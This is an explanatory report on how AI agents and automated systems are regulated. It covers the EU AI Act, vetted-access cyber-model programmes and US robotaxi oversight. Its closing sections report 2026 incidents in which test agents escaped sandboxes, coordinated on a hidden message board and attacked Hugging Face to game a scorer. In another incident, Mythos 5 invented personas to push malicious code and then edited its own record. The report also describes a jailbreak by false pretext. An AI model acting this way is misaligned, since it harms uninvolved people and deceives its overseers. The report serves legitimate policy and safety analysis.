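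Nannini and colleagues' strongest claim is that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace its drift, meaning changes in its behaviour during use, for example as it builds up a memory of past tasks. A provider assesses a high-risk system before selling it, and somebody has to assess it again after a substantial modification, which roughly means a change that the provider hadn't planned for and that affects compliance or purpose. The reasoning is good, because a provider can't show that its assessment still holds if it can't tell what has changed. It doesn't rule out all high-risk agents, though, since a provider could restrict the agent's memory, log its actions and repeat its tests every week. The argument also applies only to agents that are already high-risk.

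### Guidance on agents and the delay to 2027 and 2028

The Act does not define "agent", which Nannini and colleagues regard as a deliberate choice to regulate systems whatever their architecture. They found that as of early 2026 the EU's AI Office had issued no guidance specifically on agents, and that its help desk called its own thoughts on the subject "only preliminary". The July amendments mention "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes for the technologies an assessment body is competent to examine, and the code doesn't make any agent high-risk.

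The two passages on agentic systems in the draft guidelines are therefore the main official statement on how to classify agents. The European Commission published the draft on May 19, more than three months after the deadline in the Act. According to *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, consultation ran until July 23 and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

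The EU has postponed the high-risk duties, which leaves more time to settle these questions. The duties for uses in Annex III, including recruitment, were due to apply from August 2, 2026, and those for safety components and regulated products from August 2, 2027. The Digital Omnibus moved these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively. The EU said that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's guide *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission had proposed to link the start of the duties to the readiness of the standards, but lawmakers chose fixed dates. Companies can plan around fixed dates, though the standards may still not be ready by then.

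Until December 2027, then, the furniture company can rank its applicants without taking on any high-risk duties under the Act. Some systems will stay exempt for longer. If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, and one unit sold in time protects later units of the same type and model. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.)

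This exception makes sense for a lift controller that stays the same for 15 years. An office agent may get a new underlying model every few months, and its provider would have to decide each time whether the change was significant. The Act's preamble treats a significant change as equivalent to a substantial modification, which the provider identifies by checking the change against the system's original assessment, but an agent that went on sale before the deadline may never have been assessed.

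## Vetted-access programmes: judging the user

The EU AI Act classifies a system by the use its provider intends. Some AI companies have begun to vet their customers. The public gets a model with strict safeguards, or no access, while approved people and organisations get a less restricted model.

The main examples are in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders ask for much the same help. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code". A programmer who wants to repair the flaws and a thief who wants to exploit them could both type those words, so strict filters obstruct defenders too. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were frequently refused. OpenAI argued in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that risk "isn't defined by the model alone"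 and also depends on who the user is and how much access they have.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started its programme in February 2026 and now calls it Daybreak. Individual applicants must pass a government ID check and "know your customer" checks, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI also requires a paid plan and a hardware security key, a small physical device for logging in. It rejects anyone under 18, and the programme isn't available in every region.

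Organisations fill in a form about who they are and how they plan to use the models. Someone with authority to sign must attest that the answers are true, then pass an ID check. OpenAI's terms allow only "legitimate, defensive, and authorized security purposes", and an approved organisation may give access only to its own staff who need it.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers of access. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around the general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol for work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and testing repairs, but the model itself can still refuse requests. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less often. In OpenAI's tests on advanced requests, such as getting past a login or combining several flaws into one attack, Sol completed 1.5% with ordinary access and 2% with Blue access,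 while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%. On this measure, nearly all the extra risk comes with the Red tier.

The tier a user needs also depends on the model. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had delayed its next model, Astra, after it reached a critical level of hacking ability in safety tests. By November, Blue users had fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but needed Red access for the same on Astra. So OpenAI uses a model's capability to decide how much vetting its users need.

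OpenAI monitors approved users, though it has published little about how. In April it warned that it might limit access for customers whose data it doesn't retain and for those who use its models through another company's platform, because it can see less of what they do.

Individuals can lose their approval if they turn off the extra account security or no longer have a suitable key. An organisation breaks its contract if it gives false information or doesn't report a change in its answers. It must also tell OpenAI immediately if it suspects that someone is using its access without permission or for an unapproved purpose. OpenAI can suspend a customer without a refund, at its "sole discretion". If someone misuses an organisation's credentials and a third party claims damages from OpenAI, the organisation has to pay, with no cap on its liability.

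In April, OpenAI was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. By September, thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using it, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026).

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic began with a much smaller group. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it judged too dangerous for general release because of its hacking skills, and gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) puts the first group at roughly 50 organisations and adds about 150 more, based in over 15 countries.

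OpenAI mainly checks whether applicants are who they claim to be and have a legitimate use. Anthropic also considered whose software most needed protection. It estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. The project's stated purpose was defensive.

Partners got a model that the public couldn't use, and by June they had used it to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. *Project Glasswing*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's safety report on the model, says that classifiers check partners' conversations for misuse but don't block anything. This lets defenders work without interruption, but Anthropic may discover misuse only after the model has helped with it. Neither of Anthropic's two announcements explains how a partner could lose access.

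On June 2, Anthropic wrote that no developer it knew of had safeguards strong and precise enough to release such a model to everyone. A week later it released Fable 5, and the dispute over Amazon's bypass followed. Anthropic still offers Fable to the public and restricts access to Mythos. According to *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide, the September version of Fable declines high-risk requests in the life sciences as well as cybersecurity, or passes them to another model.

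### The first users of GPT-5.6

In June 2026 the US government helped choose users. President Trump's executive order of June 2 had provided for developers to "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners" for early access to powerful models, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. The order gives no criteria for choosing these partners, according to a copy of the firm's note on Mondaq.

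Later that month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners approved by officials. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had made such a request before an American model's release. A source told Axios that the model's "Mythos-like" capability prompted the request. OpenAI judged that the model fell short of the "critical" level in its safety framework.

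The preview opened on June 26 to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) reports that OpenAI shared names and the government gave feedback. The public doesn't know what officials checked. Critics told Roytburg and Nolan that a system without published criteria or an appeal process would let the government favour some companies over others. OpenAI also objected, saying the arrangement kept its best tools from defenders and shouldn't become the "long-term default".

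After further government tests, OpenAI announced that it would release the model publicly on July 9. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a White House official who denied that the administration had approved the release: "No such permission is required or granted". This matches the order, which makes cooperation voluntary. But two weeks before OpenAI agreed to the preview, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, so OpenAI had a strong reason to accept a request.

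The administration had drawn up a framework for such cases by August but did not plan to publish it. Fortune (2026) reports that the thresholds and the list of trusted partners were unknown to the public and much of the industry. It was also unclear whether any foreign government would qualify, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

### A false story and a real espionage campaign

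In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations around the world, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a small number of them. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the work. The group's operators had told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security company and were testing defences. Anthropic banned their accounts and notified the organisations affected.

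The campaign shows that a declaration of intent is of little use when nobody checks it. It is weaker evidence against vetted access, because the operators told their story to a model rather than to somebody who asked for a passport and company records. Daybreak would have required more of them, but an intelligence service can forge a passport, set up a company or recruit somebody who works for a genuine one.

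Even a genuine ID establishes only who the applicant is. OpenAI acknowledged in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) that wider access would also require more confidence about which systems people were targeting and whether they had permission. The extortionist in the software-repair example could use his real name, have no criminal record and still lie about his contract with the hospital. In export-control terms, his lie would be a red flag only if somebody noticed that the story didn't fit, and the simplest check would be to ask the hospital.

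Security companies may be better placed to do that than OpenAI. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a scheme in which firms such as Accenture, CrowdStrike and NCC Group use the restricted models on behalf of their customers. The firm, not the customer, has access to the models, and the two agree on what the firm may test. An impostor would find it harder to fool a consultant who has met the hospital's security team than to get through a web form, but OpenAI then has to trust the consultant.

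The main argument for vetting, despite these gaps, is that it makes attacks more expensive and leaves a record. A criminal whose account gets banned can open another with a new email address in minutes. Under Daybreak he would need a new identity that passes the checks, and another security key if OpenAI blocked the first. Investigators would also have a name to start from, or at least a forged document. This probably deters ordinary criminals more than governments, which can afford false identities and whose spies may be out of reach of foreign courts. OpenAI says on its application page that the checks should substantially reduce the risk but won't prevent all misuse.

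### Stolen and borrowed access

A small group gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group got in through an outside contractor's systems. According to Fortune (2026), which cites Bloomberg, one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group had used the model continuously, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg reported the breach about two weeks later. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the breach affected its core systems.

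Better vetting of the 50 partners would not have prevented this, because the group got in through one of Anthropic's suppliers. The case also suggests that Anthropic was slow either to detect the group or to remove it. Misuse is hard to spot when people behave like ordinary researchers, and this group was apparently doing nothing harmful.

OpenAI's hardware keys protect well against thieves who steal or guess a password, but they don't stop an approved user from lending a colleague the key or taking money to run somebody else's requests. OpenAI forbids customers to share their credentials, but it can enforce the rule only if it detects the sharing. For its newer GPT-6 Cyber model, it also requires organisations to connect from an internet address it has approved, which makes a stolen login less useful elsewhere.

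Companies make mistakes with their own checks too. OpenAI has apologised for a technical fault in its verification process. It removed access from the affected Blue accounts and told their owners to reapply. Some of those owners had presumably gained access without a proper check.

### An honest user with a wayward agent

The hospital's security team would pass every test in either programme, because its members have real names, a real employer and a defensive purpose. But passing would not have stopped their agent from finding a password and logging in to the manufacturer's internal systems.

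Vetting might even make such an accident more likely. Approved users get a model that has fewer filters or is trained to refuse less. A model that is more willing to break into a system on request may also be more willing to do so as a step towards some other goal. OpenAI warns more generally that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks from "misuse or misalignment" (misalignment is when a model pursues something its users don't want).

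OpenAI's remedies address what the agent can do instead of the user's character. OpenAI advises customers to run security work in an isolated environment, away from the open internet and sensitive live systems, and to specify which systems the agent may touch. It also "strongly" encourages customers of its coding agent, Codex, to switch on automatic review, which checks actions that need elevated permissions before the agent takes them. An agent confined to a list of approved systems couldn't have logged in to the manufacturer's systems. But most of this is advice, whereas the hardware key is a condition of individual access, so OpenAI is stricter about who logs in than about what their agent can reach afterwards.

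### Models with no gate

Nobody has to apply to use an open-weight model. Users can train it further to remove its refusals, and no provider can see what they ask or close their account.

Restricting access to the best models therefore gives defenders a head start until unrestricted models catch up. In February, OpenAI expected many capable hacking models to become widely available, including some with open weights. On June 2, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months and could release them without safeguards. The six-month mark has just passed. If Axios' source was right about GPT-5.6, at least one competitor, OpenAI, was faster, though it did put safeguards on its model.

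The head start is useful only if defenders repair flaws before it ends. Anthropic wrote in June that confirming, reporting and patching flaws had replaced finding them as the bottleneck. A patch protects a system only once someone installs it, and hospitals and water companies are often slow to update old equipment.

### Who gets left out

Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced tools. Its roughly 200 partners and OpenAI's 2,000 organisations are a small fraction of that. Willison (2026) defended the original restriction from outside the company in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. But a restriction that is reasonable as an emergency measure for a few weeks is harder to defend as a permanent way to distribute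 security tools.

Small organisations have the strongest complaint about Glasswing. If access goes first to those whose failure would affect 100 million people, a rural hospital has to wait, although criminals may find it easier to attack than Apple. The hospital benefits when Apple or Microsoft repairs software it uses, but not when the flaw is in an obscure scheduling program. Anthropic offers a scanning product that runs on its public models, and OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for defenders such as water utilities, community banks and local governments. Subsidies help with the price and some of the training, but a hospital with no security staff still needs somebody to run the tools.

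Foreign users face another barrier. OpenAI is starting its subsidy in the United States, and an independent researcher in an unsupported region can't get access to Daybreak, however good her record is. She may still look for flaws in software that Americans use, but with weaker tools. Lutnick's exemption for Mythos 5 in June also covered only American organisations at first.

Researchers who work alone also have less to show than companies do. OpenAI wrote in April that it wanted "clear, objective criteria" and didn't think it appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. But according to its help page, support staff can't overturn a failed verification or explain which check the applicant failed, though some applicants may try again. An explanation would also show dishonest applicants what to fix, but OpenAI could let an independent reviewer see the reasons for a failure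 and correct mistakes without disclosing those reasons.

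## Automated vehicles: permission to operate that depends on conduct

California licenses the companies that run driverless cars and can suspend a licence if the cars drive badly. American regulators of these cars consider capability (how much of the driving a system is designed to do), intended use (where its maker means it to drive) and observed behaviour (what happened on the road).

### Levels and operating domains

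Engineers sort driving systems with a scale from the standards body SAE International. At Level 0 a person does all the driving. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), from the federal vehicle safety regulator, defines the other levels:

- Level 1: the system steers or controls the speed, but not both at once.
- Level 2: the system can do both, but the driver must stay fully engaged.
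- Level 3: the system does all the driving in some circumstances, and the driver must be ready to take over when it asks.
- Level 4: the system does all the driving in certain circumstances, with nobody ready to take over.
- Level 5: the system does all the driving everywhere.

Levels 3 to 5 count as automated driving systems. The robotaxi company Waymo describes its cars as Level 4.

The levels depend on what the maker intends as well as what the car can do. A company could sell a car as Level 2 even if it drives itself across town quite well, as long as the company tells the driver to keep watching the road. NHTSA limits this choice for test cars. It treats a prototype as an automated driving system if the developer intends the finished version to be one, even with a safety driver in the seat. Without that rule, a developer could call its test cars Level 2 and report fewer of their crashes.

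The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to drive, such as particular streets, speeds, weather and times of day. A Level 4 vehicle's domain might be a loop around an airport at 15 miles an hour or a whole city at night. The maker chooses the domain, like the intended purpose in the EU AI Act, but software can enforce it, for example by rejecting a trip that would take a robotaxi off its map. California requires companies to certify that cars for public use cannot drive themselves outside their domain.

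A company can also shrink the domain when its cars drive badly. Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its freeway service after some drove through construction zones at speed, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

### The Standing General Order

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required the manufacturers, software developers and fleet operators named in an attached list to report crashes that involve automation. It doesn't apply to private owners. The agency's older rules produced quarterly reports on a limited set of deaths and injuries, and only when somebody had alleged a defect.

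A company must report a qualifying crash on a public road if the system was engaged at any time during the crash or the 30 seconds before it. The company can't leave out a crash on the grounds that the software handed control back just before the impact. A crash also counts if the vehicle hit nothing but its braking or steering allegedly contributed to someone else's collision. The reporting deadline runs from the day the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news report or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't verified the facts.

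An amendment that took effect on June 16, 2025 relaxed the deadlines and narrowed the scope:

| Crash | Before | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user hit | One day, with an update within ten | Five days |
| Air bag deployment | Five days | Five days |
| Vehicle towed away, automated driving system | Five days | Five days |
| Vehicle towed away, Level 2, with none of the harms above | Five days | No report |
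| Other crashes, automated driving system | Monthly, for all crashes | Monthly, if damage probably exceeds $1,000, or for lesser damage if the vehicle hit something or no other vehicle was involved |

Companies must update a five-day report if they get materially new information, but no longer have to file a monthly report when nothing has happened. A late, incomplete or untruthful report can cost up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

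NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* gives the agency's reasons. The one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency often took several days to follow up. Most companies also contacted officials immediately about serious crashes. In one case that fits this account, a Waymo car hit and slightly injured a child who ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica on January 23, 2026. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) records that Waymo told the agency the same day and filed the required report on January 28, when NHTSA opened an investigation. But early contact is voluntary, and a company with something to hide is the least likely to make it.

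Consumer Reports criticised the amendment for dropping Level 2 tow-away crashes, arguing that regulators needed better data on systems already on sale. NHTSA estimates that companies now spend 19,208 hours a year complying with the order, down from 31,319. In 2026 the agency sought a three-year renewal of its approval to collect the reports on the 2025 terms. The order itself lasts until April 2028.

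NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that companies don't have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, so nobody can turn the crash counts into crash rates. A company can also look worse because it keeps better records. A robotaxi's sensors usually capture a crash in detail, but the maker of a privately owned Level 2 car may not learn of a crash unless the owner reports it.

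### California's permits

In 2023 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued separate permits for testing cars with a safety driver, testing them with nobody at the wheel, and deploying them for public use. To test without a driver, a company had to certify that the cars were Level 4 or 5, keep a communication link to a remote operator and give the police a plan for dealing with the cars. A separate agency, the Public Utilities Commission, decided whether the company could carry passengers and charge them.

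The staging resembles a learner's progress to a full driving licence, except that a company holds the permit for its fleet. The DMV can suspend a permit immediately and indefinitely if it finds an unreasonable risk to public safety.

### The suspension of Cruise

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. In August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission let it expand its paid service to the whole city at all hours. Soon afterwards one of its cars collided with a fire truck that had its siren and lights on, and the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, according to InsideEVs.

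On October 2 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her too. The car stopped, but its software failed to detect that she was underneath, and it dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour while trying to pull over. Pulling over after a collision is normally sensible, so a review of the car's intended behaviour might well have approved the manoeuvre.

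Cruise met California DMV officials the next day. The DMV later wrote that the company had failed to disclose the pullover. According to The Drive, the DMV saw the rest of the video only after another government agency told it that the car had moved again. Cruise disputed this and said it had shown officials the whole video.

The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on October 24. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) cites two grounds for suspending the deployment permit: the vehicles' performance made them unsafe for public use, and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise kept its permit to test with safety drivers, so the suspension in effect returned it to the first stage. The company stopped driverless operations nationwide and in November recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update.

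The penalties took another year:

- The Public Utilities Commission fined Cruise $112,500 over allegations that it had covered up the incident.
- NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024 for incomplete crash reports and required a plan for better compliance, as Chapman (2024) reports in *NHTSA*.
- In November 2024 Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record and agreed to pay $500,000. Under the three-year agreement, described in U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, prosecutors deferred the criminal charge.

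These add up to about $2.1 million, which was trivial for GM, as it had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. Losing permission to operate did far more damage. Cruise replaced its leaders and laid off about a quarter of its staff. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the cost of expanding it and growing competition. The suspension was probably not the only cause, but it left Cruise with no driverless service while Waymo kept growing.

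The case also exposes a weakness in regulation by conduct. Three weeks passed between the collision and the suspension, and for part of that time officials depended on Cruise to tell them what its car had done. The company's concealment failed because the collision happened on a city street and several agencies were investigating.

### Waymo and the school buses

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing, then drove around it near children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists a media report as the source. The Standing General Order didn't require Waymo to report the incident because there was no crash. NHTSA reasoned that similar incidents had probably gone unnoticed, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

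The school district in Austin, Texas, then documented 19 violations. It asked Waymo to stay off the roads while children travelled to and from school, which would have narrowed the cars' operational design domain. Waymo refused, but in December it announced a voluntary recall, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The recall covered 3,067 vehicles and consisted of a software update that Waymo said it had finished installing by November 17.

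The violations continued. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes one in Austin on January 12, 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. An inspection of the software alone might have missed this failure, because the car's question was sensible and a person gave the wrong answer.

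Five other vehicles passed the same bus, and the Waymo car had been the first to stop for it, so human drivers on that street did no better. But Texas law requires every driver to stop, and a software fault, unlike one driver's impatience, can recur across a whole fleet.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the reported violations had happened after the company said it had completed the fix (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replies that it has had no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). A later fix may have worked, although schools were closed for part of that period and police don't issue a citation for every violation.

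NHTSA also plans to identify "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles and measure them with objective, repeatable tests, which would add to its evidence from the road. Jonathan Morrison, who runs the agency, wants manufacturers to know "with certainty" whether a vehicle meets the requirements. Officials aim to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends. A stopped school bus would be an obvious test, but before the first incident, nobody might have thought to test how a vehicle handles a construction zone or a pedestrian underneath it.

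### How many miles are enough?

When he announced the recall, Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said its cars had twelve times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers (quoted in Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*). Kusano and colleagues at Waymo reported a similar figure in a 2025 study. Over 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, the cars had 92% fewer such crashes than the researchers estimated human drivers would have over the same distance in those areas.

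That is good evidence about a fairly common kind of harm, although the researchers worked for the company. The comparison group includes people who were drunk, tired or driving old cars, so Waymo's advantage over a sober driver in a new car could be smaller than its advantage over the group's average.

Deaths are much rarer, so the record takes far longer to become informative. Suppose a fleet drives *n* miles without a death. If the chance of a death is *p* on each mile, and the miles are independent, the chance of such a clean record is:

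(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ᵖⁿ

We can take the highest rate reasonably compatible with the record to be the one at which this chance is 5%. Then *pn* is the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. After no events in *n* miles, the 95% upper bound on the rate *p* is therefore about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

The United States has recently had roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. If a fleet drove 100 million miles without a death, the upper bound on its death rate would be 3 per 100 million miles, so it could be two and a half times as deadly as human drivers. The fleet would have to drive 250 million miles without a death to lower that bound to the human rate, which would take about two years and five months at two million miles a week. A single death would raise the requirement to about 395 million miles.

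Even that assumes the risk stays the same, but a company updates its software many times in two years, and each update may remove old faults or add new ones. Miles driven on quiet suburban streets are also weak evidence of safety on freeways. For some risks, miles may be the wrong unit. To judge how often Waymo's cars pass school buses illegally, officials would need to know how many stopped buses the cars met, and they can't work that out from the 19 incidents in Austin or the fleet's mileage.

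### From cars to software agents

Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) uses British law on automated vehicles as a model for deciding who is liable when an AI agent causes harm. Once a car is driving itself, that law moves responsibility for the driving from the person inside to the company behind the system. Interface argues for a similar shift as users lose control over agents, though it acknowledges that cars are physical and do a narrower job than agents.

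The operational design domain applies well to AI agents, and resembles OpenAI's advice to specify which systems an agent may access. For the hypothetical software-repair agent, the domain could consist of the hospital's scan server and the manufacturer's download page. Staged permission also applies well. A provider could first run the agent on copies of the software, then on live systems with a person approving each action, and only later without approval.

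Crash reporting would be harder to apply to AI agents. Under a rule like NHTSA's, the manufacturer's phone call would count as notice and start the five-day reporting period, even before the hospital had checked the facts. But the hospital got that call only because the manufacturer noticed the login. An agent's misconduct may appear only in private logs, whereas a car crash leaves dents and witnesses, and Austin's school buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing their stop arms.

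Agents also have no obvious equivalent of miles. Suppose the provider counts tasks, and the agent completes 3,000 without an unauthorised login. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be one in 1,000. If customers ran 100,000 similar tasks a day, that would allow 100 unauthorised logins a day. But customers' tasks aren't really similar to the 3,000 counted. Repairs on a sealed network provide almost no evidence about what the agent will do when it finds a password on the internet.

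AI agents are also harder than cars to locate and to trace to an operator. California could remove Cruise's driverless cars from its roads because officials knew who ran them and where they were. A company's agent can run on servers in another country and act in several places within a minute. NHTSA can send its order to a list of named companies, but nobody has a complete list of the people running agents, especially those who have downloaded an open-weight model.

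The vehicle rules are also designed mainly for companies whose cars do harm by accident. A robotaxi passenger can choose a destination but can't tell the car to ram somebody, whereas the extortionist chooses his agent's target and would be the operator responsible for reporting the attack.

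## Two agent incidents in 2026 and the rules on reporting them

In July 2026, during two separate tests of hacking skill, AI agents attacked people and companies that had nothing to do with the tests, although nobody had asked the agents to do so. OpenAI was testing its own models in one case, and a British government institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in the other.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

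OpenAI tested how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent had to use a specified flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. It worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and was supposed to have no internet access or contact with the other agents. OpenAI ran the models without many of the safeguards on its public products in order to measure what they could do.

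METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research, estimates that about 1,200 agents found each other on an unauthorised message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files there between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

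The apparent motive was a better test score. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. They had worked out the flags by other means, but concluded from reading about the test online that the scorer would check how they got them. METR found that they seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's own version of the scorer never checked how flags were obtained, so the agents could have submitted theirs days earlier.

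The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, or unethical, but took part anyway. One paused because of such doubts until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some refused to join, but of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon took part.

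### Who noticed, and when

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* summarises OpenAI's first account, in which OpenAI's security team discovered the strange activity, Hugging Face stopped it on its own systems, and the two companies then got in touch. The later timeline is less flattering to OpenAI, because Hugging Face cut the agents off on July 13 and announced the breach on July 16, before OpenAI's alarm went off on July 19. By then, agents were breaking into one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI linked the activity to the Hugging Face breach the next day and disclosed the link on July 21.

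OpenAI had missed several earlier signs. An agent first left a note for other agents during a training run on May 12. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On July 4, heavy agent traffic knocked out an internal service that agents were using to communicate. The security team rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board. The people leading the response didn't know the board existed. OpenAI then resumed the tests, and by July 8 the agents had a new board.

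After the attack, OpenAI locked away the research model and delayed training of its most advanced models. It now requires automated monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools in training or testing. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The signs from May to July are likely to help the state, because harm is easier to foresee once a milder version has happened. OpenAI can reply that it had tested the sandbox and that the agents got out through flaws nobody knew about.

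### Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. In late July it asked agents to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report*, staff ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. They left internet access on and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to see the most the models could do.

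In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people to press the maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent harmful files to real people and publicly offered help to other agents working on the challenge. Some of those agents later used accounts it had left behind.

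The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. But it acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on alert people rather than any technical barrier. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic also judged the behaviour severe.

On July 28, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems and stopped all the runs within about an hour. The team was watching the institute's networks in general, and nobody had set up monitoring of what the agents did during the test.

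### Telling the model that the target was real

Mythos 5 often wrote that its targets were simulated. If that was an honest mistake, better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident with a simulated internet, so that nobody could be hurt.

When an agent works for a long time, software periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added statements that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, or that the internet was real. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. In separate copies, they asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

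With about four such additions, the model was more likely than not to answer that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with 16, it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed. They then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", because the model's errors always favoured carrying on. For example, Mythos 5 concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument, and every one they observed supported the idea that the maintainer was simulated.

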